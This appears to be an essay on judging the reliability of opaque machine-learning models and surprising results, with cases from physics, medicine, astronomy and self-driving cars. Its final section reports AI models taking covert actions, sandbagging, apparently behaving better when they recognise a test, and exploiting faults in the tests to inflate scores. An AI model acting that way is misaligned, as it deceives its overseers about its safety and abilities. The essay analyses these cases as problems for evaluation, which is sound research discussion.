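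Relativity helped the physicists find the second error, because it predicts that neutrinos should not be measurably slower than light either. But if the cable had added exactly 60 nanoseconds, repairing it would have given the speed that relativity predicts, and they might never have checked the oscillator. Measurements with other detectors reduced the risk of missing such an error. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS beam* (2012) describes one that used the same satellite receivers and atomic clocks as OPERA but sent the time signal to a different hall. ICARUS therefore shared some of OPERA's possible faults but not the loose cable, and its neutrinos arrived at the expected time. In May 2012, OPERA and other detectors at Gran Sasso measured a new beam of short bunches and found no difference from the speed of light.

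### Prayer and drifting continents

In 2001, the Israeli doctor Leonard Leibovici published a randomised trial of prayer in the Christmas issue of the *British Medical Journal*, which traditionally carries odd or humorous papers. He used the records of 3,393 patients who had had bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996. In July 2000, long after all the patients had gone home or died, he divided them at random into two groups, and someone said a short prayer for the recovery of one group.

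Of the patients in the prayer group, 28.1% had died in hospital, against 30.2% of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the prayer group's hospital stays and fevers had been shorter, and these differences were statistically significant by the usual standard. If prayer did nothing, a difference in length of stay this large would occur in about one in 100 trials.

Leibovici later explained that he meant to ask whether anybody should believe a sound-looking trial of something completely outside the accepted picture of the physical world. He did not think people should test prayer in trials at all. Bayes's rule supports his disbelief. A result that multiplies the odds by 80 (0.8 ÷ 0.01) raises a claim's probability from one in a million to about one in 12,500, and even this overstates the evidence because he measured three outcomes.

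It gives less support to his view that nobody should run such trials. The result was probably due to chance, which repetition deals with well, and any hospital with old records could repeat the trial in a few days. The effect would almost certainly vanish. If it didn't, five independent positive trials would raise a one-in-a-million claim to about even odds. But before believing the claim, people would have to rule out fraud and faulty records, which are much more likely than one in a million and could produce any number of positive results.

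Doubt about the mechanism of continental drift led people to reject a true claim. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, argued from 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass. He pointed out that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and that the same fossils and rock formations occur on both sides of the Atlantic. He suggested that the tides and a force from the Earth's rotation had moved the continents. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak to push continents through the ocean floor. He was right about the forces, but many geologists took this as a reason to reject the movement as well.

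Geologists also had other reasons for rejecting Wegener's theory of continental drift. The historian Naomi Oreskes has argued that American geologists disliked the way Wegener reasoned, and that the lack of a mechanism was not the main obstacle, since by the end of the 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed that slow currents in the hot rock below could carry the continents. Wegener had also relied on measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving many metres a year, when it actually moves a few centimetres.

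Most geologists came to accept continental drift in the 1960s, after surveys found matching magnetic stripes in the sea floor on either side of the mid-ocean ridges. New rock forms at a ridge, takes on the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time and moves away on both sides. Geologists were persuaded by the stripes that the sea floor moves before geophysicists had agreed on the forces that move it. Errors in matching fossils would not produce magnetic stripes, so the two lines of evidence were independent, unlike OPERA's repeated measurements. As with childbed fever, critics had shown that a proposed mechanism was wrong or missing and treated this as evidence against the effect.

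### Retinas, X-rays and antibiotics

In 2018 Ryan Poplin and his colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors could not do this, even though they look at such photographs every day. The researchers trained the network on images from 284,335 patients and tested it on two other groups. Its AUC was 0.97, close to a perfect ranking.

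Such a claim is easy to check because hospitals record their patients' sex. In 2021 Edward Korot and his colleagues trained another network on images from UK Biobank, a large British health study. It identified sex correctly in 86.5% of new images from the same study but only 78.6% of those from an eye hospital. For the hospital's images, its accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes and 69.4% for eyes with disease in the fovea, the spot with the sharpest vision.

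Researchers now know part of the reason. In 2023 Parsa Delavari and colleagues studied maps of the image regions that most affected a network's answer and drew up 14 hypotheses about how men's and women's retinas differ. Nine held up on fresh images, and five of those held up again on a third set. Men's retinas, for instance, have longer and more branched blood vessels and are darker around the optic nerve. The researchers then taught these signs to 26 eye doctors, whose accuracy rose from about chance to well above it. Novice chicken-sexers improved in a similar way when they learned which shapes to look for.

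In 2022, Judy Gichoya and her colleagues reported that neural networks could predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray. Radiologists can't do this and did not expect it to be possible. The AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including some from hospitals that had supplied no training images.

The researchers tried to find out what the networks used to recognise patients' race from X-rays. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diseases did so with an AUC of 0.61. The networks could still recognise race after the researchers had filtered the images so heavily that people could hardly tell they were X-rays. Each test ruled out one candidate as the full explanation, but none identified what the networks relied on.

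William Lotter partly explained the networks' guesses about race in 2024 by showing that the settings used to take and process an X-ray affected them. In two large collections, these settings differed between patients of different races. The networks may therefore have been detecting differences in how hospitals take X-rays, perhaps in addition to differences in patients' bodies. Testing the networks at a new hospital does not separate these possibilities if its staff take X-rays in a similar way. A similar doubt applies to the face classifier said to recognise criminals.

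The discovery matters even without a full explanation, because a network for diagnosing pneumonia could use race, or something correlated with it, and no radiologist looking at the images would notice. Hospitals can act on the discovery by comparing a model's errors across racial groups, which requires only the patients' records.

Antibiotics are a different case, because a laboratory can test a model's predictions directly. In 2020 Jonathan Stokes, Regina Barzilay, James Collins and their colleagues reported how they found the antibiotic halicin. They tested 2,335 molecules on the bacterium *E. coli*, and 120 of them, or 5%, stopped it growing. They trained a neural network on these results and used it to rank about 6,000 other compounds that researchers had studied as possible drugs. Of the 99 highest-ranked compounds, 51 stopped *E. coli* growing.

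Halicin was one of the 51. Other researchers had studied it as a treatment for diabetes, and its structure is unlike that of ordinary antibiotics. It killed many drug-resistant bacteria in the laboratory and cleared two kinds of infection in mice. The team also learned much about how it works. Bacteria store energy by keeping more protons on one side of their membrane than on the other, and halicin disrupts this difference. It is less clear why the network ranked halicin so highly.

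The network raised the prior probability for these molecules from about 5% to about 50%, just as a plausible mechanism raises it for a drug. If each molecule then had a test like the trial in the first example, one positive result would have raised the probability to about 46% for a randomly chosen molecule and about 94% for one the network picked. An opaque model can therefore raise the prior probability in the way people usually expect a theory to, as long as somebody has measured how often the model's suggestions are right.

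In 2025, Denise Catacutan, Stokes and their colleagues described enterololin, a drug that attacks *E. coli* and its relatives while sparing many other gut bacteria. They found it by testing more than 10,000 molecules in the ordinary way, and used a learned model to predict where it attaches rather than to find the drug. The model predicted that it attaches to a group of proteins that moves fatty proteins towards the cell's outer membrane. The researchers checked this by growing bacteria that resisted the drug, and most of these had mutations in the genes for those proteins. The opaque model had proposed a mechanism, and the experiments could confirm it without anyone knowing how the model had arrived at it.

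Neither halicin nor enterololin has been approved as a medicine yet. A molecule that kills bacteria in mice may still harm people, so the laboratory results justify further tests but not treating patients.

### Comparing the two kinds of surprise

The OPERA and X-ray results both came from good teams and survived several checks, but they differ in what the researchers could do next.

| | OPERA's early neutrinos | Race in X-rays |
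|---|---|---|
| Theory of the instrument | Physicists could say what each cable and clock should do | Engineers can print every number in the network but cannot say what it detects |
| Tracing a fault | They measured the parts one at a time | They altered the images and watched the score |
| Prior plausibility | Very low, because a well-tested theory ruled it out | Unclear, because no theory covered it |
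| Independence of replications | ICARUS shared the clocks but not the loose cable | Other hospitals may take X-rays in similar ways |
| Known limits of use | A stated beam energy and margin of error | Unclear beyond the kinds of image tested |

Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, proposes two conditions that help with the first two rows. "Tracking" holds if researchers can establish that an instrument meets the standards of their field, and "tracing" holds if they can tell how it produced a result. His example of meeting both is the polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA. Biologists can explain what each step does and check it against accepted benchmarks. A neural network that identifies cancer from an irrelevant mark on the image fails the tracking condition, and its users may not notice. Ratti treats both conditions as matters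 of degree, which seems right, since the physicists at Gran Sasso could trace their result in principle but still needed months to do it.

A learned model has an advantage here, because its users can run the same network on thousands of altered images in an afternoon, whereas the OPERA team had to wait for two muons a week. But the users have to think of the right alteration, and nobody has a complete list of the ways in which two groups of X-rays might differ. The physicists had a complete list of the parts that could delay a signal, so they knew where to look before they suspected any one part.

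People also confuse surprise with a low prior probability. Relativity gave physicists a strong reason to doubt that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. Eye doctors had no comparable reason to think that men's and women's retinas were identical. Sex affects many parts of the body, and they had never needed to check whether it affects the retina. One good test on new patients should therefore have persuaded them more easily than one good experiment would have persuaded physicists about the neutrinos, though it would not have shown how well the network works on diseased eyes.

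Replications of learned models are often less independent than they seem. Two teams may train different networks on the same public collection of images, with the same mislabelled cases and scanner quirks. Testing a model at hospitals that had no part in building it is a better check, and has exposed many shortcuts that models had learned.

Experimental findings and learned models perhaps differ least in their limits of use. The limits of experimental findings can also be unknown, since results in mice may not hold in patients. But a physicist who knows how a detector works can predict roughly when it will fail, for instance because a signal is too faint. Korot's team had to compare their network's accuracy in healthy and diseased eyes to learn that foveal disease makes it less accurate.

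### When a model only supplies hypotheses

Halicin's history fits an argument in the philosopher Eamon Duede's *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022). Philosophers have long separated the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they show that the ideas are true. The chemist August Kekulé said that a dream about a snake biting its tail suggested the ring structure of benzene to him, but chemists don't need to examine the dream to accept the structure. Duede argues that a neural network can play the same role as the dream. If its output is only a hint about what to investigate, its opacity does no harm, because the evidence for the eventual finding comes from elsewhere.

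His clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot by its geometry, such as its volume in a certain kind of curved space, and by algebra, such as a whole number called the signature. They suspected the two were connected but did not know how. In 2021 a team that included researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right 78% of the time, against 25% for guessing, so the signature was probably related to the geometry. The team then measured which geometric quantities affected the network's accuracy most, and three stood out.

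The mathematicians combined these three into a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. Their first guess was wrong, since they managed to construct knots that broke it. They revised it and proved the following theorem, in which c is a fixed number:

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume ÷ (injectivity radius)³

The injectivity radius is another geometric measure of the space around the knot. Anyone who doubts the theorem can check its proof, which does not mention the network and would hold even if the network had been wrong about every knot.

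Duede gives two fair replies to the objection that finding the three important quantities already meant looking inside the network. The first is that the team could have found them by trying different combinations of inputs, and the second is that the proof does not use them as evidence about the network.

Duede's other example is weaker. In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and her colleagues trained a network to forecast where aftershocks follow a large earthquake. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the standard theory. By comparing its forecasts with known physical quantities, they found three measures of stress in the rock that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Duede says this greatly improved the understanding of earthquakes. But in 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's AUC with a formula that had only two adjustable numbers, compared with more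 than 13,000 in the network. This suggests that an opaque model's success is a poor guide to how much there is to discover. Duede's argument about hints still holds, since a simple formula can be tested without the network.

The argument also holds only if somebody can test the hint with reasonable effort before anything depends on it, a condition his examples make easy to overlook. A mathematician risks wasting some weeks, and a microbiologist risks wasting a few dishes of bacteria. Doctors on a neonatal ward may have no such test for a sepsis warning, or may get the result too late. Opacity can also do harm by hiding good ideas that nobody then looks for, since most of the molecules that Stokes's team did not test were ones the network had ranked low.

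Machines may make the testing cheaper. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes Adam, a robot system from the 2000s that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, then chose and ran experiments to decide between them. Adam represented its hypotheses in logic, so people could read them, but a robot could test hypotheses from an opaque source in the same way.

Duede takes a stricter view of outputs that scientists treat as findings in their own right. He thinks accuracy on new cases usually falls short of what a scientific discipline demands, and that justifying such outputs will in most cases require access to the network's reasoning. This conflicts with computational reliabilism, and the disagreement may matter a good deal. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) examined 4.9 million publications and found that methods built for prediction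 are displacing methods built for understanding in health and social research. They did not measure how researchers use the results, so it is unclear how many of these models only provide hints.

### Opaque methods and black holes

Black hole imaging is a good test of the stricter view because nobody can go and look at a black hole. The Event Horizon Telescope is a network of radio observatories around the world that together act like a dish the size of the Earth with most of its surface missing, so many different images fit its data. To choose among them, astronomers use programs that add assumptions, for example that the image should be smooth. In 2019 they published a picture of M87*, the giant black hole in the galaxy M87, showing a bright ring around a dark centre. They trusted the ring because several programs with different assumptions produced it, but not the bright spots on it, whose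 positions changed from program to program.

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers can use opaque learned models in the same way and have little need to make them explainable. They set four conditions:

- the training data must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities;
- researchers must keep track of the biases that their choices introduce;
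- they must first test the model where other methods have already given good results;
- where no such results exist, the model's output must agree with that of independent methods.

The first three are enough for routine work, such as watching a known black hole for changes, but anything new also requires the fourth. Another example of routine work is a search for asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope images. Volunteers found 1,488 trails, researchers trained a network on these, and the network proposed 2,487 more. Astronomers confirmed 1,701 of the proposals by looking at the images, even though nobody knew how the network recognised a trail.

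The program PRIMO does less well by these standards. It was trained on more than 30,000 simulated images of black holes and used to fill in detail the telescopes had not captured, which made the M87* ring about twice as sharp. Doboszewski and Elder do not trust the added detail. The simulations assumed a mass for the black hole that came partly from the 2019 image, and PRIMO was then applied to the observations behind that image, so its agreement with the image is not independent evidence.

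They worry most about the opacity of the simulations themselves, which people wrote by hand. Astronomers compared their simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, with eleven facts from observation. None of the standard simulations matched all eleven. Six less conventional ones did at first, but each failed at least one when the astronomers ran it for longer. The astronomers could not tell whether the physics was incomplete, a measurement was wrong or the calculation was too coarse. The physicists at Gran Sasso could disconnect a cable and measure it, but the astronomers had no equivalent check.

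According to USC Viterbi's *Self-learning neural network cracks iconic black holes* (2025), a team under Michael Janssen trained a neural network on millions of synthetic data sets and reached the surprising conclusion that the black hole Sagittarius A* is spinning at close to its maximum speed. Morgridge Institute's *Throughput computing enables astronomers to use AI to decode iconic black holes* adds that the magnetic fields around it seem to behave differently than the usual theories predict, which Janssen found exciting. Live Science's *Artificial intelligence is not a miracle cure* reports that Reinhard Genzel, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on this black hole, was sympathetic but unconvinced, partly because of the quality of the telescope data.

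The network's uncertainty estimates cover only which of its simulated black holes fits the data best. If none of them is close to the real one, the network still selects the nearest. Doboszewski and Elder do not assess Janssen's claim in detail, but by their conditions the claim needs support from a method that does not rely on these simulations.

Evidence of that sort now supports the ring around M87*. In 2022 Makoto Miyoshi and his colleagues reanalysed the 2017 data and argued that if the image covers a wider patch of sky, a single elongated bright spot fits better than a ring. Lai, Thyagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Independent interferometric observable confirms black hole shadow in M87\**, respond with a learned model that they trained on pictures unrelated to astronomy. It uses only combinations of the telescope signals in which the calibration errors of individual telescopes cancel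 out. On the best data from each of 2017, 2018 and 2021, they found a ring of about the same size with all three sizes of patch they tried. The ring was less clear on some poorer data, which may explain why others had missed it.

Lai and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say it confirms the ring "unequivocally". Their model shares no simulations and few calibration errors with the earlier programs, so its agreement with them is much stronger evidence than PRIMO's. However, it learned its own assumptions about what pictures look like from its training images, and nobody wrote those assumptions down. It also uses the same telescopes' data, so an error that survives the cancelling would affect every method.

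The ring can be checked against estimates of the black hole's mass that do not depend on the telescope network. Its size implies a mass about 6.5 billion times that of the Sun. Astronomers who tracked the motion of stars near the centre of M87 had already estimated 6.6 billion, but others who tracked gas estimated 3.5 billion, which would make the ring too small for the telescopes to resolve easily. Lai and colleagues expect new observations from the James Webb Space Telescope to narrow the range.

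## Testing reliability without a known mechanism

A sepsis warning is easier to check than a picture of a black hole, because the hospital can see whether the baby develops sepsis. But the hospital can only count how often past warnings came true, while the doctor has to decide how to treat the next baby. Relying on any test therefore requires an assumption about how future cases will resemble the tested ones.

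| Test | What researchers do | What they assume about future cases |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Set aside some of their cases and score the finished model on them | They come from the same source, in the same mix |
| External validation | Score the model on cases from other places or times | They differ from the original cases no more than the outside ones did |
| Prospective trial | Let the model affect real decisions and compare the results with a control group's | Patients, staff and model stay as they were in the trial |
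| Monitoring in use | Record errors and harm after release | Conditions change slowly enough for someone to notice in time |

The tests are in rough order of strength, with monitoring last. Monitoring covers the cases people care about, but it usually has no control group and finds faults only after they have done harm.

### Held-out data and conformal prediction

Suppose researchers fit a sepsis model to 10,000 patients and test it on another 1,000 from the same hospital. If it is right about 950 of them, its accuracy on further patients of the same kind very probably lies between 93.5% and 96.5%. This estimate requires only that the researchers picked the 1,000 at random and kept them out of the fitting. If they try 50 models on those patients and report the best score, it will overstate that model's accuracy.

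Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues began developing in the 1990s, uses held-out cases to put a margin of error around each new prediction. For example, hospital staff using a model to predict how many days a premature baby will stay might want ranges that contain the true number at least 80% of the time.

1. The ward takes nine babies who played no part in building the model and compares each predicted stay with the real one.
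2. It lists the errors in order of size: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 and 15 days.
3. It multiplies 80% by the number of babies plus one, which gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, and takes the eighth error on the list, 10 days. (If the answer were not a whole number, it would round up.)
4. When the model predicts a stay of 30 days for a new baby, the ward reports a range of 20 to 40 days.

Including the new baby's error, there are ten errors. If any of the ten babies could equally well have been the new one, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, which would make it no more than 10 days.

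This argument works for any model, however opaque. A bad model gets the same guarantee, though its ranges will be too wide to be useful. With nine babies, the ward can't get a 95% guarantee, because the rule requires a tenth error and the list has only nine.

The argument does require the babies to be exchangeable, which means that every order of arrival is equally likely. Suppose the ward starts taking sicker babies and the model's errors double, to 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 14, 16, 20 and 30 days. A margin of 10 days now covers only five of the nine babies, or 56%, and the staff could not detect this drop from the calculation.

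Statisticians have partly solved this problem. If the ward knows how its mix of babies has changed, it can give more weight to past errors for the kinds of babies that have become more common. Another version widens the margin after each miss and narrows it after each success, which keeps the long-run share of correct ranges near 80% even when conditions change. However, it adjusts to a change only after its ranges have been wrong for some babies.

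The guarantee also holds only on average. If one baby in five is born very early, the ranges could miss all of those babies and still be right 80% of the time. Conformal prediction therefore does not solve the problem of choosing which cases to consider when judging whether a source is reliable.

### Equal scores from different models

Two models can do equally well on held-out data and still make different predictions about cases that the data do not contain. Alexander D'Amour and about 40 colleagues, mostly at Google, called this problem underspecification in 2020. They used an epidemic as one example. In its early weeks, the number of infected people grows at a rate that depends on the difference between how fast patients infect others and how fast they recover.

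Suppose one model assumes that each patient infects 0.3 people a day and that 10% of patients recover each day. Another assumes 0.6 people and 40%. Both predict growth of about 20% a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But each patient infects three people in all under the first model and only 1.5 under the second. If nobody tries to stop the epidemic, it reaches about 94% of the population under the first model and about 58% under the second.

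D'Amour and his colleagues trained one design of photograph-classifying network 50 times, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. The 50 networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs held out from training but differed much more on blurred or pixelated ones. Networks for detecting eye disease also performed similarly on the usual test but differed on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

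A hospital that buys one of these networks cannot tell from the usual score how the network will perform with a new camera, but it can test this directly if someone thinks to. In the epidemic, doctors could choose between the models by finding out how long patients stay infectious, which is a small piece of knowledge about the mechanism. More early case counts could not have settled the choice.

### Outside hospitals

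External validation can expose a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the available data but not necessarily elsewhere. In 2018 John Zech and his colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

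About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, against about 1% of those from the NIH. Zech's team found that a network could tell where an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, and that ranking patients by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for predicting pneumonia. The pneumonia network had apparently relied partly on signs of where each X-ray was taken. Testing it on more X-rays from the same two institutions would have kept confirming its high score, but recognising the hospital system did not help in Indiana, where all the X-rays came from one system.

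Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, included a model for predicting sepsis in its software, and hundreds of hospitals used the model. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and their colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, of which 843, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 cases.

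Another Michigan study found a further problem in 2024. The model's AUC was 0.87 if the researchers counted predictions from any point in a patient's stay. It fell to 0.62 if they counted only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, little better than guessing, if they stopped at the point where doctors ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied on signs that the doctors already suspected sepsis. Testing it at a hundred hospitals would not have revealed this if all of them had counted the late predictions. (Epic has since revised the model and advised hospitals to fit it to their own patients.)

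As with the face classifier, the researchers could find each model's fault without explaining the model. They did need some knowledge of hospitals, for instance that the proportion of X-rays showing pneumonia varies between hospitals, or that a doctor who orders a blood culture is already worried about the patient.

### Storms missing from the data

Outside hospitals and archives can't supply a kind of case that nobody has recorded. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and their colleagues imitated this situation by removing hurricanes and typhoons of categories 3 to 5 from the training data of FourCastNet, a machine-learning weather model. They then had it forecast category 5 storms, the strongest kind. The model forecast a storm each time but underestimated its strength, typically putting it at about category 2.

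The usual scores for weather models would hardly reflect this fault, because they average over the whole globe and many days, while violent storms affect a tiny area on a few of those days. A forecaster who relied on such a score would not discover the fault until people needed to evacuate.

The researchers also tried removing strong storms in only one ocean from the training data. The model could still forecast strong storms there fairly well, because it had learned from similar ones elsewhere. So it could apply what it had learned in one ocean to another, but not what it had learned from weak storms to strong ones. A user could hardly have guessed this from the model's average accuracy.

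Traditional weather programs calculate the wind from the laws of motion and heat, which also hold in storms stronger than any on record. This gives forecasters a reason to trust the programs outside the tested range, and it is probably the best argument for wanting a mechanism. The argument isn't conclusive, because the programs also contain approximate formulas, such as those for clouds, that people have tuned to past weather.

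### A trial of breast screening

MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, tested a learned model through the decisions radiologists made with it. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

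In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a commercial program scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also highlighted suspicious areas (The ASCO Post, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*).

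The main worry was that screening with the program would miss cancers. The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening misses them, either before the next screening or within two years of the last. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 women compared with 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

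The researchers had decided in advance to accept the program as no worse than the usual method if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The top of the confidence interval is an 18% increase, so the program passed. But the interval also includes no difference, so AusDoc's title overstates the result when it says the program cuts interval cancers by 12%.

There is better evidence that the program helped in other ways. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the program and 73.8% without it, a difference that chance would not easily produce. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the program raised the number of cancers detected by 29% and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused illness, and the trial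 has not shown that fewer women die.

The researchers could test the program without knowing what it responds to in a mammogram. But their result applies only to this program working alongside radiologists in a Swedish screening service. The trial did not test letting the program clear low-risk women without a radiologist.

### What a record without failures shows

People often want to know how safe something is when it hasn't failed yet. Suppose its chance of failing is p each time, and the occasions are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is then

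(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a drug has caused no serious reactions in 300 patients, the true rate could still be about 1 in 100. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no serious reactions in 300 patients would be less than 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It can be used without knowing how the drug works, but it assumes that each future patient faces the same risk as the past ones.

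In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. If the company wanted to measure the death rate to within 20%, it would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish the cars' safety before their release.

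Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million miles without an injury would be enough. Rarer harms require more testing, and the rarest are often the ones people most want to rule out.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven 271 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Most of that driving was to carry passengers. But people have died in crashes that involved its cars. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes one from September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell and was hit by another car.

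A single death raises the 3 in the rule to about 4.7 and the distance needed to about 435 million miles. It is fair to count a crash in which somebody else hit the Waymo, because the human figure also includes deaths that the surviving driver did not cause.

*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, has the latest peer-reviewed figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025. Waymo's cars drive more than most people do in dense districts and late at night, when crashes are more common. Human drivers with the same mix of places and hours would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver in those areas. The table compares Waymo with human drivers matched in this way.

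| Outcome of the crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% |
| An airbag deployed | 86% lower | 80% to 93% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% |

Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports 359 fewer crashes with injuries for the first row, but states that fatal crashes are still too rare to compare directly.

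Researchers outside the company have found similar results. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that the rate for crashes with injuries was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little.

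*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) also mentions a comparison based on insurance claims, which found substantial reductions too. Police reports and insurance claims have different faults, so their agreement is stronger evidence than more police reports would be. But no law requires companies to report their mileage, so the IIHS had to use the figures that Waymo publishes voluntarily. An error in those figures would distort any comparison that uses them, as OPERA's clock distorted every neutrino's measured arrival time.

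Infobae cites some critics who object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with all human-driven cars, including old ones. They think the results mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. This matters little to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi with an average driver, but a government that could instead require automatic braking on every new car needs to know which part of the system prevents the crashes. Comparing Waymo with people who drive new cars with automatic braking would help to answer that without requiring an explanation of Waymo's software.

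The record also applies only to the kinds of roads it covers. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the period the IIHS studied. The company later opened a freeway service, then paused it in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to fix how its cars handled construction sites.

### When the model or the world changes

Monitoring is meant to catch changes of this kind. Hatherley lists several causes of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was built or tested on and those it is used on. A hospital may replace its records software, so that the model receives the same information in a different format. Wealthier people may move into the area and bring a different pattern of illness. A celebrity may announce a rare diagnosis, leading many more people to ask for a test.

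Developers usually respond by updating the model, but this weakens the evidence from its past record. Hatherley notes that small changes to the training data, or even to the order in which the model receives it, can greatly change the model's behaviour. If two hospitals each update their copy of a system on local patients, the copies may start giving different diagnoses for the same symptoms. One hospital's record then becomes less and less useful for judging the other's copy.

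He distinguishes occasional updates in response to known faults from a process that continuously feeds new cases back into the model. Continuous updating adapts fastest, but it leaves the shortest record for each version. Suppose a hospital has used a model for 30,000 patients without a serious failure and updates it every 1,000 patients. If the updates make no important difference, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If each update might change the model completely, only the last 1,000 patients count, and the rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000. Retesting each version on a fixed set of old cases helps, but only with the faults those cases can reveal.

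### Systems that respond to a test

Testing is much harder when a system can behave differently because it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test, for instance from the position of the steering wheel, and to turn on their full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would have given the same false result. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust while the cars drove on ordinary roads.

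Volkswagen's engineers wrote that program deliberately, but a language model may pick up a similar difference in behaviour from its training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a study of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user or doing badly on a task on purpose. They trained two OpenAI models to avoid such actions. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for a smaller model.

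After this training, the models' written reasoning more often included remarks that the situation was probably a test. The researchers altered the reasoning and found that covert actions became rarer when it described the situation as a test and more common when it did not. They could not rule out that the improvement came partly from models recognising the tests.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model recognises 90% of tests and never takes a covert action in those. In the other 10%, it takes one 4% of the time, so its overall rate in testing is 0.4%. If the model never mistakes ordinary use for a test, its rate in ordinary use is 4%, ten times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the 0.4% rate but would not reveal the 4% rate. Conformal prediction fails in the same way, because tested and untested cases are not exchangeable.

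Researchers can make tests look more like ordinary use, for example by building them from real past requests, and can monitor the model after release. They can also inspect its internal workings for signs that it is treating a situation as a test. But a test that looks realistic to a person may still differ from ordinary use in a way the model detects.

A model can also get a good score by cheating. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026 METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that sometimes exploited faults in the tests instead of doing the work. Depending on how METR scored the cheating, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours.

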